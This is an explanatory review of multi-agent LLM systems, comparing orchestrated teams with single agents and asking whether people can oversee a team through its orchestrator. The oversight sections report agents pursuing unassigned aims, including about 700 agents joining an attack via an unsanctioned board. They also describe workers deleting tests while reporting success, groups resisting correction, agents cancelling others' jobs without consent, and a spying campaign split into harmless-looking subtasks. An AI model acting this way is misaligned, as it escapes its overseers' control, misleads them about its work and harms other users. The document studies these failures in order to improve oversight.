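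Kim and colleagues also report that in the same tests, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These are estimates of the extra work that errors cause, based on the tokens in each run's records, not failure rates. On the four benchmarks with larger samples, independent teams failed on 63% of tasks, centralized teams on 54% and single agents on 53%.

Kim and colleagues also suggest that adding agents brings little or no benefit once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This rule held for 15 of 16 pairings of a model with SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench, but its statistical support is weaker than they suggest. In their regression, the rule corresponds to an interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents, which was no longer significant once they accounted for having only six benchmarks. Only the single agent's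 score by itself remained significant, which mostly shows that teams also do well on easy benchmarks.

Their model also correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of the combinations they had held back. But those combinations came from the same six benchmarks, so developers can't assume it would be as accurate for a different kind of task.

### Why parallel and step-by-step tasks give different answers

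The records of individual runs help explain the opposite results on Finance Agent and PlanCraft. To make a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralized team split the task among three workers. One researched the recipe, another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third did the crafting. The first two jobs used up messages and steps without making progress on the wall.

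For a question about a merger, a single agent searched the news, then the company filings, then other sources one at a time, without going very deep into any of them. The centralized team assigned regulation and news to one worker, filings to another and the effect on the company's operations to a third. The workers didn't have to wait for each other, and the orchestrator could combine their findings at the end.

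The difference is larger when the total number of steps is fixed. If three workers share the steps of one agent, each gets about a third of them. That can be enough to read one set of filings, but in a step-by-step task each worker first has to use steps to find out what the previous one did, and may have few left for its own work.

In the online shop, the delivery lookup can run in parallel, but the refund depends on the billing check. Giving the refund to a separate worker therefore mainly adds another message that might leave out the word "pending".

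Larger teams also need more turns. Kim and colleagues fitted their averages with the formula T = 2.72(n + 0.5)^1.724, where T is the number of turns and n the number of agents. It predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. Anthropic's 1,000-agent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests that the formula doesn't apply to every system, since those agents shared results through a database instead of discussing them.

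### The case for keeping everything in one context

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued in its 2025 article *Don't build multi-agents* that teams of agents are fragile because they spread context and unstated decisions across their members. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) contrasts this view with that of Anthropic, whose team of research agents had outperformed a single agent by 90.2%.

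Suppose the shop has one worker write its refund page and another write its confirmation emails. The page promises refunds within three days, and the emails promise them within ten. The orchestrator hadn't anticipated the question, so each worker had to choose its own number. Each text is fine separately, and the conflict appears only when somebody reads them together. A single agent would probably have had its first choice in context when it wrote the second text.

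The two companies disagree less than it seems, since Anthropic also advises against teams for work with many dependencies. Two agents writing parts of the same program constantly make decisions that constrain each other, which research subagents reading different sources seldom do. LangChain treats divided context as a design problem and considers the choice of what each agent sees central to designing a team. In the example, that would mean putting the refund period in both task messages, which works only if somebody knows in advance that it matters.

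Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical version of the case for one context. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent has in its context, and M the messages that a team writes from C. A standard result called the data processing inequality then states that

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. In other words, a summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises.

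The same holds for errors. If Pₑ is the lowest error rate achievable with the given information, then Pₑ(C) ≤ Pₑ(M), because an agent that has C could write the same messages itself and then decide as a reader of those messages would. In the shop, C is the charge record that includes the word "pending", and M is the report "Number 1042 is a duplicate".

The guarantee depends on two assumptions. The first is that the single agent makes perfect use of its context, but real models often miss details in long texts. Tran and Kiela show that when a model uses its context badly enough, well-organised messages can work better than the full context. The second is that the messages come from material the single agent also has. Research subagents bring back facts from web pages that the lead agent never opened, so the inequality doesn't show that a lead agent would do better without them.

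Tran and Kiela tested the idea on questions that require several facts in sequence. They gave a single model its whole thinking budget in one call, or divided the same budget among the members of a team. They used Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. With 500 thinking tokens, the average accuracy over the four models and two sets of questions was:

| Design | Average accuracy |
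|---|---|
| One model, one call | 39.0% |
| Two debaters and an aggregator | 38.0% |
| A planner, workers in sequence and an aggregator | 37.6% |
| Workers with different roles and an aggregator | 36.5% |
| A planner, workers in parallel and an aggregator | 34.2% |

The design in the last row, the closest to an orchestrator with workers, scored almost five points lower than the single call. Tran and Kiela report that single calls were the best design, or statistically tied with the best, at every token budget except 100, which was too small for useful reasoning.

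Gemini 2.5 Pro is a partial exception. On one set of questions it scored 60% in a single call and 66% as a team of sequential workers. Tran and Kiela found that Gemini's visible thinking in a single call tends to stop well short of the budget, and that a team produces more because it makes several calls. The team may therefore have done more thinking on the same nominal budget.

These questions have to be solved in order, so the result agrees with the PlanCraft result. It doesn't conflict with the gain on Finance Agent, where agents had to gather material over many steps.

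Anthropic found a much bigger loss when each agent had only part of the evidence. In tests published in August 2026, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts held by individual agents pointed to the right one. With most Claude models, groups chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of cases, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running Mythos 5, the strongest model tested, reached about 85%.

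The agents in these groups were peers who discussed the question and voted. An orchestrator that prompted each agent for every fact it held might do better, but it would need some indication that the unshared facts mattered. The large difference between models also suggests that teams can lose less from dividing context among agents as models improve.

### Does a model have to direct the work?

One can measure what an orchestrator's decisions add by comparing the orchestrator with a fixed program, as suggested earlier for Anthropic's Research system. Meng and Zhang (*ODSA*, 2026) ran a similar comparison on exam questions and programming problems.

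Their orchestrator never tries to solve the problem itself. It has three actions:

- **Discover:** a new worker attempts the problem from the beginning, in a direction the orchestrator suggests.
- **Compare:** a worker reads several earlier solutions and writes a better one.
- **Accept:** a worker looks for errors in a proposed answer. If it finds none, the run ends. If it does find one, it adds its own corrected solution.

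The workers receive only the problem and the material for their action, while the orchestrator keeps the whole history. The orchestrator can call workers up to 20 times before it has to propose an answer, and this limit resets if the answer is disputed. The run must end after five proposed answers.

One of the alternatives was a fixed procedure. A program collected a set number of independent solutions, and one last call wrote an answer from them. Meng and Zhang chose the number so that the procedure cost about as much as the orchestrated runs:

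| Test and model | Single call | Fixed procedure | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemma 4 31B | 42.7% | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-OSS-120B | 45.3% | 52.7% | 50.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.0% | 69.3% | 75.3% |
| LiveCodeBench, Gemma 4 31B | 81.3% | 90.0% | 95.3% |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS-120B | 86.7% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.7% | 98.7% | 99.3% |

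The orchestrator scored higher than the single call every time, but cost roughly 9 to 22 times as much. It scored higher than the fixed procedure three times, tied with it twice and scored lower once. Most of these differences are small, given that each test had only 50 problems and one problem changes the score by two points. Much of the gain over a single call evidently comes from trying several solutions and combining them, which ordinary code can coordinate.

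This orchestrator had less to do than most. It never divided a problem into parts or gave workers different tools, so the comparison does not show how well a program could replace the lead agent in a research system.

A developer can also keep the orchestrator and make its workers cheaper. *PROGROUTER* (Li, Abdelmoniem and Wang, 2026) describes a system in which a coordinating agent picks the next role, such as programmer or analyst, and separate software picks the model to play it. The software estimates how much progress each model would make. It gives progress more weight when the job is far from finished, and cost more weight as the budget runs out. A strong model may therefore fix a difficult bug, while a cheaper one does the final formatting. Li and colleagues report lower costs than the main alternatives, with strong results on programming, mathematics and question answering.

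### Errors by the orchestrator

An orchestrator can check its workers, but its own mistakes affect the whole team. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined failed runs in four systems with GPT-4o as the orchestrator and GPT-4 or GPT-4o as the workers. People read the records and attributed each failure either to the orchestrator, for errors in planning and routing, or to a worker, for errors in using tools. On average, they attributed 67.7% of the failures to the orchestrator.

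The share was 79% in the worst system, which retrieved information from several sources. Its orchestrator often failed to reconcile conflicting reports. Other orchestrators lost track of what the team had already done and either repeated steps or stopped too early.

This doesn't show that these systems would do better without an orchestrator, because a single agent also has to plan and could have made many of the same mistakes. The counting method also tends to raise the orchestrator's share, because when a worker fails and the orchestrator tries to recover, the recovery is one more decision it can get wrong. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains the result.

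Zhu and colleagues also tried newer models as orchestrators, on 679 tasks with seven workers. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 44% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 29% and GPT-5 only 12%. On its low reasoning setting, GPT-5 used about 69% fewer tokens and got 30.2% of individual steps right, up from 25.1%. They call this a "reasoning trap", in which the model's own reasoning crowds out the instructions and reports in its context.

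By contrast, *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a study of small models, found that letting only the orchestrator think before acting raised the score on a mathematics competition by 18.4 points and on a test of general assistant tasks by 3.7. With that change, a team of 8-billion-parameter models matched a single 32-billion-parameter model with the same kind of tools on the assistant tasks. Without the orchestrator's thinking, moving from one agent to a team gave mixed results. The two findings are compatible if some reasoning helps an orchestrator and a lot hurts, but the models and tasks differ too much to tell.

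Zhu and colleagues also describe an orchestrator's uncertainty with an equation. If pᵢ is the probability that it picks worker i, its uncertainty is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. This is zero when it is sure of its choice, and highest when every worker seems equally suitable. They model the change over time as

H(t) = A e^(−γt) sin(ωt + φ) + β ln(t + 1) + H₀.

The first part is a wave that dies down as the orchestrator settles on an approach. The second grows slowly as more text fills the context, and H₀ is a constant. The equation is a reasonable way to describe the two effects, but its close fit to the data is weak evidence for it. It has six adjustable numbers and the main test covered a six-step window, so it could have fit many other patterns just as closely.

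The orchestrator may not need the strongest model on the team. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models on BrowseComp-Plus, centralized teams with strong workers did better than those with a strong orchestrator in all three model families. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator with strong workers scored 42%, while a team of only strong models scored 32%. These results cover one benchmark and few combinations, so developers should try both arrangements on their own tasks.

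### What developers report

Failures in a team of agents don't always have a single cause. An influential 2025 study, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri and colleagues, sorted them into 14 kinds, which Kim and colleagues summarise as faulty specifications, misalignment between agents, and faulty verification. The shop's mistaken refund could fit any of these three groups, since the orchestrator may have written an incomplete task, the refund agent may have misread the billing report, or the system may have had no check before the payment. The systems studied are now old, but the categories are still useful for working out what to fix.

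*Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) examined problems that developers had reported in 21 open-source projects, including AutoGen, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. Of 22,848 closed reports, 944 concerned multi-agent features and were kept for the study. The most common category was orchestration and execution, at 22.0%, followed by memory and shared state, at 14.7%.

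In the first category, 62 reports concerned coordination and handoffs, and 40 concerned agents or tasks that ran in the wrong order. In one report, a sequence stopped after its first agent. In another, a group of agents kept repeating their tasks, and the agent that should have combined the results never ran. A third described a CrewAI manager that didn't delegate to the other agents, similar to the complaints on CrewAI's forum.

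Rehman and colleagues conclude that weak coordination causes more trouble than the limits of individual agents. The data only partly support this, because the researchers had already removed the roughly 96% of reports that weren't about multi-agent features. Many of the remaining problems are also ordinary software bugs. A better model in the orchestrator won't help if code fails to start the next agent.

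### Forty-five agents and a forum

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of a large team with no orchestrator. It gave each of 45 agents its own virtual machine, the same prompt and access to a shared forum, and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents chose where to look and reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent then decided whether each reported flaw was real and new, but assigned no work.

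For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents and told each of them which section of code to search. Both groups used Claude Mythos Preview:

| | Agents with a forum | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per flaw | About 100,000 | About 310,000 |
| Where they searched | Anywhere in the projects | Assigned parts of the core code |

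The team with the forum seems about three times as efficient, but it could also search easier places, and roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the core code. Anthropic judges the two methods comparable when only flaws in the core code are counted. Even that comparison isn't fair, because the team used some of its tokens to search elsewhere.

Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the independent agents found nine that the larger team had missed. Assigning each agent a place to search makes some agents look in less promising places, while agents that choose for themselves can concentrate where they expect to find more. In this test, the agents with the forum also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. A company that wants thorough coverage may do best to use both methods.

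Searching for flaws suits a team without a leader because a flaw that one agent misses doesn't spoil another's work. Other tests by Anthropic show where some central control would help. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 created a branch with the same name. In another test, agents had to share a system for running jobs and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million. An orchestrator could assign branch names and turns on the job system, but a few lines of ordinary code could do the same.

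Anthropic also directly tested the effect of having a leader, by asking teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Some teams could organise themselves, some received a list of roles to fill, and some were told to take assignments from one agent, named as chief executive. The choice of prompt made little difference. All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace that human players couldn't follow.

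The choice of model mattered much more. In teams of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but merged few because the changes often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents worked on the same files and still merged most of their changes, the kind of shared work Cognition had warned about.

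The chief executive in these teams had little authority beyond its title. Every agent had its own machine and access to the shared repository, and Anthropic doesn't describe any software that stopped an agent from starting work without an assignment. The test therefore shows that naming a leader in a prompt changed little, but it doesn't show what an orchestrator could do if the other agents ran only when it called them.

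## Can people oversee a team of agents by overseeing its orchestrator?

People can oversee a team of agents only in part by overseeing its orchestrator. The orchestrator's record shows which tasks it gave out and which reports it received, but it can miss work that workers pass to one another, things they leave out of their reports, and ways they influence each other through shared files. A team with a central agent may also have nobody checking the finished work. When Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues tested teams of agents in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), having the central agent review its workers' output didn't reliably make a team as safe as a single agent. Giving one of the workers responsibility for the safety of the whole result worked better.

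### The argument for central oversight

Nobody can read everything a large team of agents writes. The 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem wrote about two billion tokens in just over a day, which would take one person more than ten years to read without a break. The lead agent's record would be far shorter.

He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, credit central orchestration with "clear accountability and control". They also consider it well suited to systems that people supervise, because it makes the flow of data explicit. For supervision of the orchestrator to be enough, three premises have to hold:

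1. All delegation passes through the orchestrator.
2. The orchestrator's record shows what the team is pursuing.
3. Correcting the orchestrator corrects the team.

In the online shop, the refund agent would then work only on tasks from the orchestrator. An employee who read those tasks and the replies could tell that the team was about to refund a pending charge, and could prevent it by changing the orchestrator's instructions.

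He and colleagues rely on earlier work for the advantages of central control. In their own user study, 13 people tried two versions of a planning tool. Both versions had a central planner, so the study doesn't show whether central control makes a team easier to oversee.

### Aims that nobody assigned

The underlying worry is that a group of agents may pursue an aim that no person gave it. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* quotes a 2025 warning by Hammond and colleagues that groups could develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual".

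Suppose the shop rewards its agents for closing complaints quickly. The orchestrator starts writing shorter tasks, the billing agent reports the first duplicate it finds, and the refund agent stops asking questions. Each change is small, but together they lead the team to refund anyone who complains, whether or not there was a billing error. Anthropic likewise warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might add up to unwanted results for the group.

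An aim can also start with a few agents and spread to others. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 separately run OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to pursue an aim nobody had assigned, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on another company. Nobody had set these agents up as a team, so they had no appointed orchestrator for people to oversee.

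An orchestrator might not have prevented it. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator is an important reason they defer to other agents. If so, a worker that readily follows its orchestrator may also follow a note from another worker.

### Delegation around the orchestrator

In the basic version of LangChain's subagents pattern, all delegation passes through the main agent, because a worker starts only when the main agent calls it. Handoffs are the clearest exception to this. In the double-charge run with the OpenAI Agents SDK, someone who read only the triage agent's record would see only one of the three routing decisions.

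Workers can bypass a central agent in other designs too. A Claude Code subagent can start its own subagents, and the main agent may learn of their work only through the first subagent's report. In the 1,000-agent run, helpers claimed tasks in a shared database, so the lead agent's messages may not show how each helper got its task.

Developers can respond by recording the whole run. A full trace lists every agent's model calls, tool calls and handoffs, so the shop's employee could follow the customer from triage to delivery. A prototype by He and colleagues is meant to let people supervise the steps as well as the final answer. It draws the plan as a graph that shows each step's agent, inputs, outputs and logs. A person can run one step, read the result and change the next step before it starts. In the shop, that person could see "pending" in the billing lookup before the refund agent ran.

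This works for a plan with a handful of steps. With a thousand agents, nobody has time to read the full trace, which is the problem central oversight was supposed to solve. Another model can search the trace for trouble, but it may share the agents' weaknesses, so Anderson recommends monitors from a different family of models.

### What condensed reports hide

The orchestrator's record is sometimes the best one to monitor. Anderson describes a hacking group that used Claude to split a spying campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and give them to other Claude agents. A person who read one worker's record might have found nothing wrong, but the orchestrator probably had the pieces together in its context.

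But the record is much weaker evidence of how the workers reached their results. With the default `output_mode` in LangGraph's old supervisor package, for example, only a worker's final message enters the shared history. A coding worker told to make a failing test pass could fix the bug or delete the test. If it then truthfully reported "All tests pass", the orchestrator's record would look the same either way.

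Typed results, such as the fixed report format in Deep Agents, help with omissions that developers can foresee. They don't reveal wrong entries or problems that no field covers. For example, a report that records whether all tests pass won't reveal a deleted test unless it also lists which tests the worker changed.

### Notes that outlast a correction

Workers that share a data store can influence one another without going through the orchestrator. Suppose a refund agent writes in the shop's shared notes, "Pending duplicates are safe to refund." An employee notices a bad refund and tells the orchestrator never to refund pending charges. The orchestrator includes the new rule in its next task, but the next refund agent also reads the old note and has to choose which to follow. A refund agent that has already started may not receive the new rule.

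In a handoff, correcting the first agent has even less effect, because it is no longer active. Anderson also points out that a group can resist correction even if each member accepts it. In the shop, an employee might stop a refund agent, and the orchestrator might then treat the missing result as a failure and start another one. The orchestrator and the stopped agent would both be following their instructions.

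The shop could let workers add notes under their own names but allow only an employee to change the rules that every agent reads. Prove2Me has a similar but strict limit, under which no agent can change a theorem's statement once another has posted it. The runtime could also delete old notes or mark them as unconfirmed.

Such limits stop a worker from rewriting the rules, but it can still post a false note where it is allowed to write. Agents can also pick up ideas from ordinary work, such as a code comment. Banning all shared writing would close more of these routes, but the agents could no longer share useful discoveries that way.

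Checks on the workers themselves don't depend on the orchestrator being at the centre. Examples are the classifier in the 1,000-agent run that Martin describes and the charge check in the shop's refund tool. These checks work only on the tools they cover, and they may miss harm spread over many harmless-looking actions. They also can't block an omission, such as a failure to test the finished product.

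### Eight coders and a project manager

An omission of that kind explains much of what went wrong in the teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, by Shen, Zhu and colleagues, reports that agents can act in misaligned ways as a group even when each has been trained to behave well. Srinivasan and colleagues built on that work by asking why this happens and what prevents it.

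In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them means treating at least 27, which costs $108,000, more than the $100,000 budget for all 100 patients. The agents knew both goals and had to decide which one to give up.

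In a second task, they built a program that recommends 50 news articles out of 90. The goals were to include at most 5% misinformation and to attract at least five million views. These goals also conflicted, because the most popular articles were mostly misinformation.

The basic team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager read the existing code, split the job into eight parts and gave one to each coder. The coders shared a workspace but could not message one another. This design is close to what central oversight requires, because every assignment came from one agent.

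Srinivasan and colleagues compared the team with a single agent on five Claude models, usually with about 30 runs for each combination of model and design. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught, or the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation. The table shows how far the team fell below the single agent:

| Model | Sepsis, percentage points | News, percentage points |
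|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of these models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer therefore can't predict how safely a team will behave from tests of the same model working alone or of the team on a different job.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. They had a model read the transcripts and mark whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, whether any had noticed harm to patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did each of these less often than single agents. Across the five models, an agent noticed the harm in only about 27% of the basic team's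 runs.

Staying within an assignment is usually good behaviour, because an agent that edits other agents' work without permission can also cause harm. This makes the failure hard to spot by watching only the orchestrator. A project manager's record could list eight sensible tasks and eight finished modules without showing that the combined program would send sepsis patients home.

### What made the team safer

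Srinivasan and colleagues then changed the team in several ways. In one version, the manager named one of the eight coders as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and authority to edit any file. In another, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work and shared it with every coder. The table gives the estimated gain in safety score over the basic team, pooled across the five models:

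| Design | Sepsis, percentage points | News, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent, for comparison | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The combination of lead and specification was the most reliable. However, the averages don't show how much the results differed between models. On the sepsis task, a group chat raised the Mythos Preview team's score by 54 points but slightly lowered the Opus 4.6 team's.

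Having the project manager review each coder's work did not reliably help, whether or not the manager was told to look for safety problems. Requiring coders to report concerns to the manager did not reliably help either. One likely reason these changes failed is that a coder who never tests the complete program has no concerns to report. The manager also lacked the coders' tools for editing files. Having other agents review the work and telling every coder that it was personally responsible also did not reliably help.

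The safety lead and the specification seem to help in different ways. On the sepsis task, differences in testing, noticing harm and attempting a fix accounted for 76% of the safety lead's benefit but only 6% of the specification's. The specification probably made the coders more cautious in their own modules. The central agent was useful for stating the safety goal, but the authority to act on that goal worked best when held by an agent that could test and change the program.

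The percentages are less certain than the gains because Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the team designs at random but only observed which agents tested and fixed the program. On the news task, the same behaviours explained just 16% of the single agent's advantage, and this result wasn't statistically significant.

A higher safety score also isn't always better. A program that treated every patient would catch every case but spend $4,000 on each patient. With both changes, the Mythos Preview team scored about 25 points above the ordinary single agent, whose choice is the study's main baseline. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested a single agent with extra safety instructions, and the combined design generally scored near the top of the range between the two single agents' scores.

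A third set of tests covered consulting proposals, from waste management at a car plant to ways around sanctions. A judge model rated each proposal's ethics from 1 to 7. Teams running Opus 4.1 scored lower than a single agent, but adding an independent ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation raised their scores above the single agent's.

Adding managers didn't have the same effect. When the prompts put business first, an Opus 4.7 team without a hierarchy scored 0.81 points below the single agent, and a team in which a partner delegated through four managers scored 0.95 below. But many of the single-agent runs had no score. In the four scenarios with complete data, the team without a hierarchy scored 0.68 below and the team with managers scored 0.51 below, so it isn't clear which kind of team was better.

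All these results come from Claude models. Developers who use other models should test a safety lead before relying on one.

### One agent per user

The sepsis coders all worked for the same client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people and have to share something. It compared one agent that served everyone with a team in which each person had their own agent and the agents could message one another. The shared agent isn't an orchestrator, because it has no workers.

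The study covers five models and 77 scenarios in four simulated settings. Apart from the group orders, the figures below are for Claude Opus 5:

| Setting | Measure | One shared agent | One agent per user | Effect of a leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | Value of finished work, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% | Large improvement |
| Developers merge code before a deadline | Value of merged changes, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% | Improvement, but a stated order of priority did about as well |
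| Urgent patients need places at a full clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | Clearer instructions used instead |
| People share a group order or booking | One person's special request honoured | About twice as often as the team | About half as often | No clear improvement |

In the budget setting, the leader was an extra agent with no jobs of its own. It raised the score by 13 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model, the number of users and the leader's powers. It helped even when it could only give advice. When instructed to rank jobs by value, it also beat the shared agent in groups of four and eight users, though not in the largest groups.

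That last comparison favours the leader. Paliskara and colleagues told the leader to spend the budget where it would do the most good and not to split it equally among the teams, while they told the shared agent to do its best for everyone. The leader may have won because its instructions were closer to the scoring rule. This may also partly explain its advantage over a team without a leader.

Larger groups had a problem resembling diffusion of responsibility. As the number of users rose from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action on the budget fell from 66% to 10%. In the clinic, information often reached an agent that didn't use it. In 80% of the cases where a patient's details arrived over several calls and Opus 5's team missed the deadline, some agent had all the facts by the end. Instructions to book urgent patients the same day and act on information from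 relatives raised the team's overall success from 71% to 95%, above the shared agent's 84%.

Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group orders and let only a leader check out. With Opus 5, this saved the special request in 47% of cases, compared with 46% when they reran the cases unchanged. The leader could still place the order before reading the request. A software check that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages saved it in 73% of cases.

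Message logs can also mislead people who use them to supervise agents. In the original runs, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request in at least 94% of cases, but it had the request in its context when it placed the order in only 47% to 67%. A useful trace has to record what each model received on each call as well as what other agents sent.

### Better coordination and safer behaviour

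The leader in the budget setting, which decided whose jobs should run, improved coordination. Paliskara and colleagues scored the value of the completed work. The safety lead in the sepsis task instead had to find out whether the finished program would harm patients and, if so, change it.

A team can score higher while behaving worse. In the budget setting, agents running GPT or Qwen models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without those users' agreement about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A developer who judged a leader by the score alone might therefore choose one that overrides people.

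The shop could have the same problem. A good coordinator would make sure that the customer gets both a refund and a delivery date and that no two agents do the same work. But it could still pay refunds for pending charges, and pay them faster. A safety lead would compare finished refunds with the bank's records and have the authority to stop further payments. One agent could hold both roles, but the shop would need to test it for both.

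Neither study measures how well people supervise a team, because no person was watching during the runs. A direct test would give some reviewers only the orchestrator's record and others a full trace, allow both groups equal time, and count how many harmful results each group caught before they took effect.
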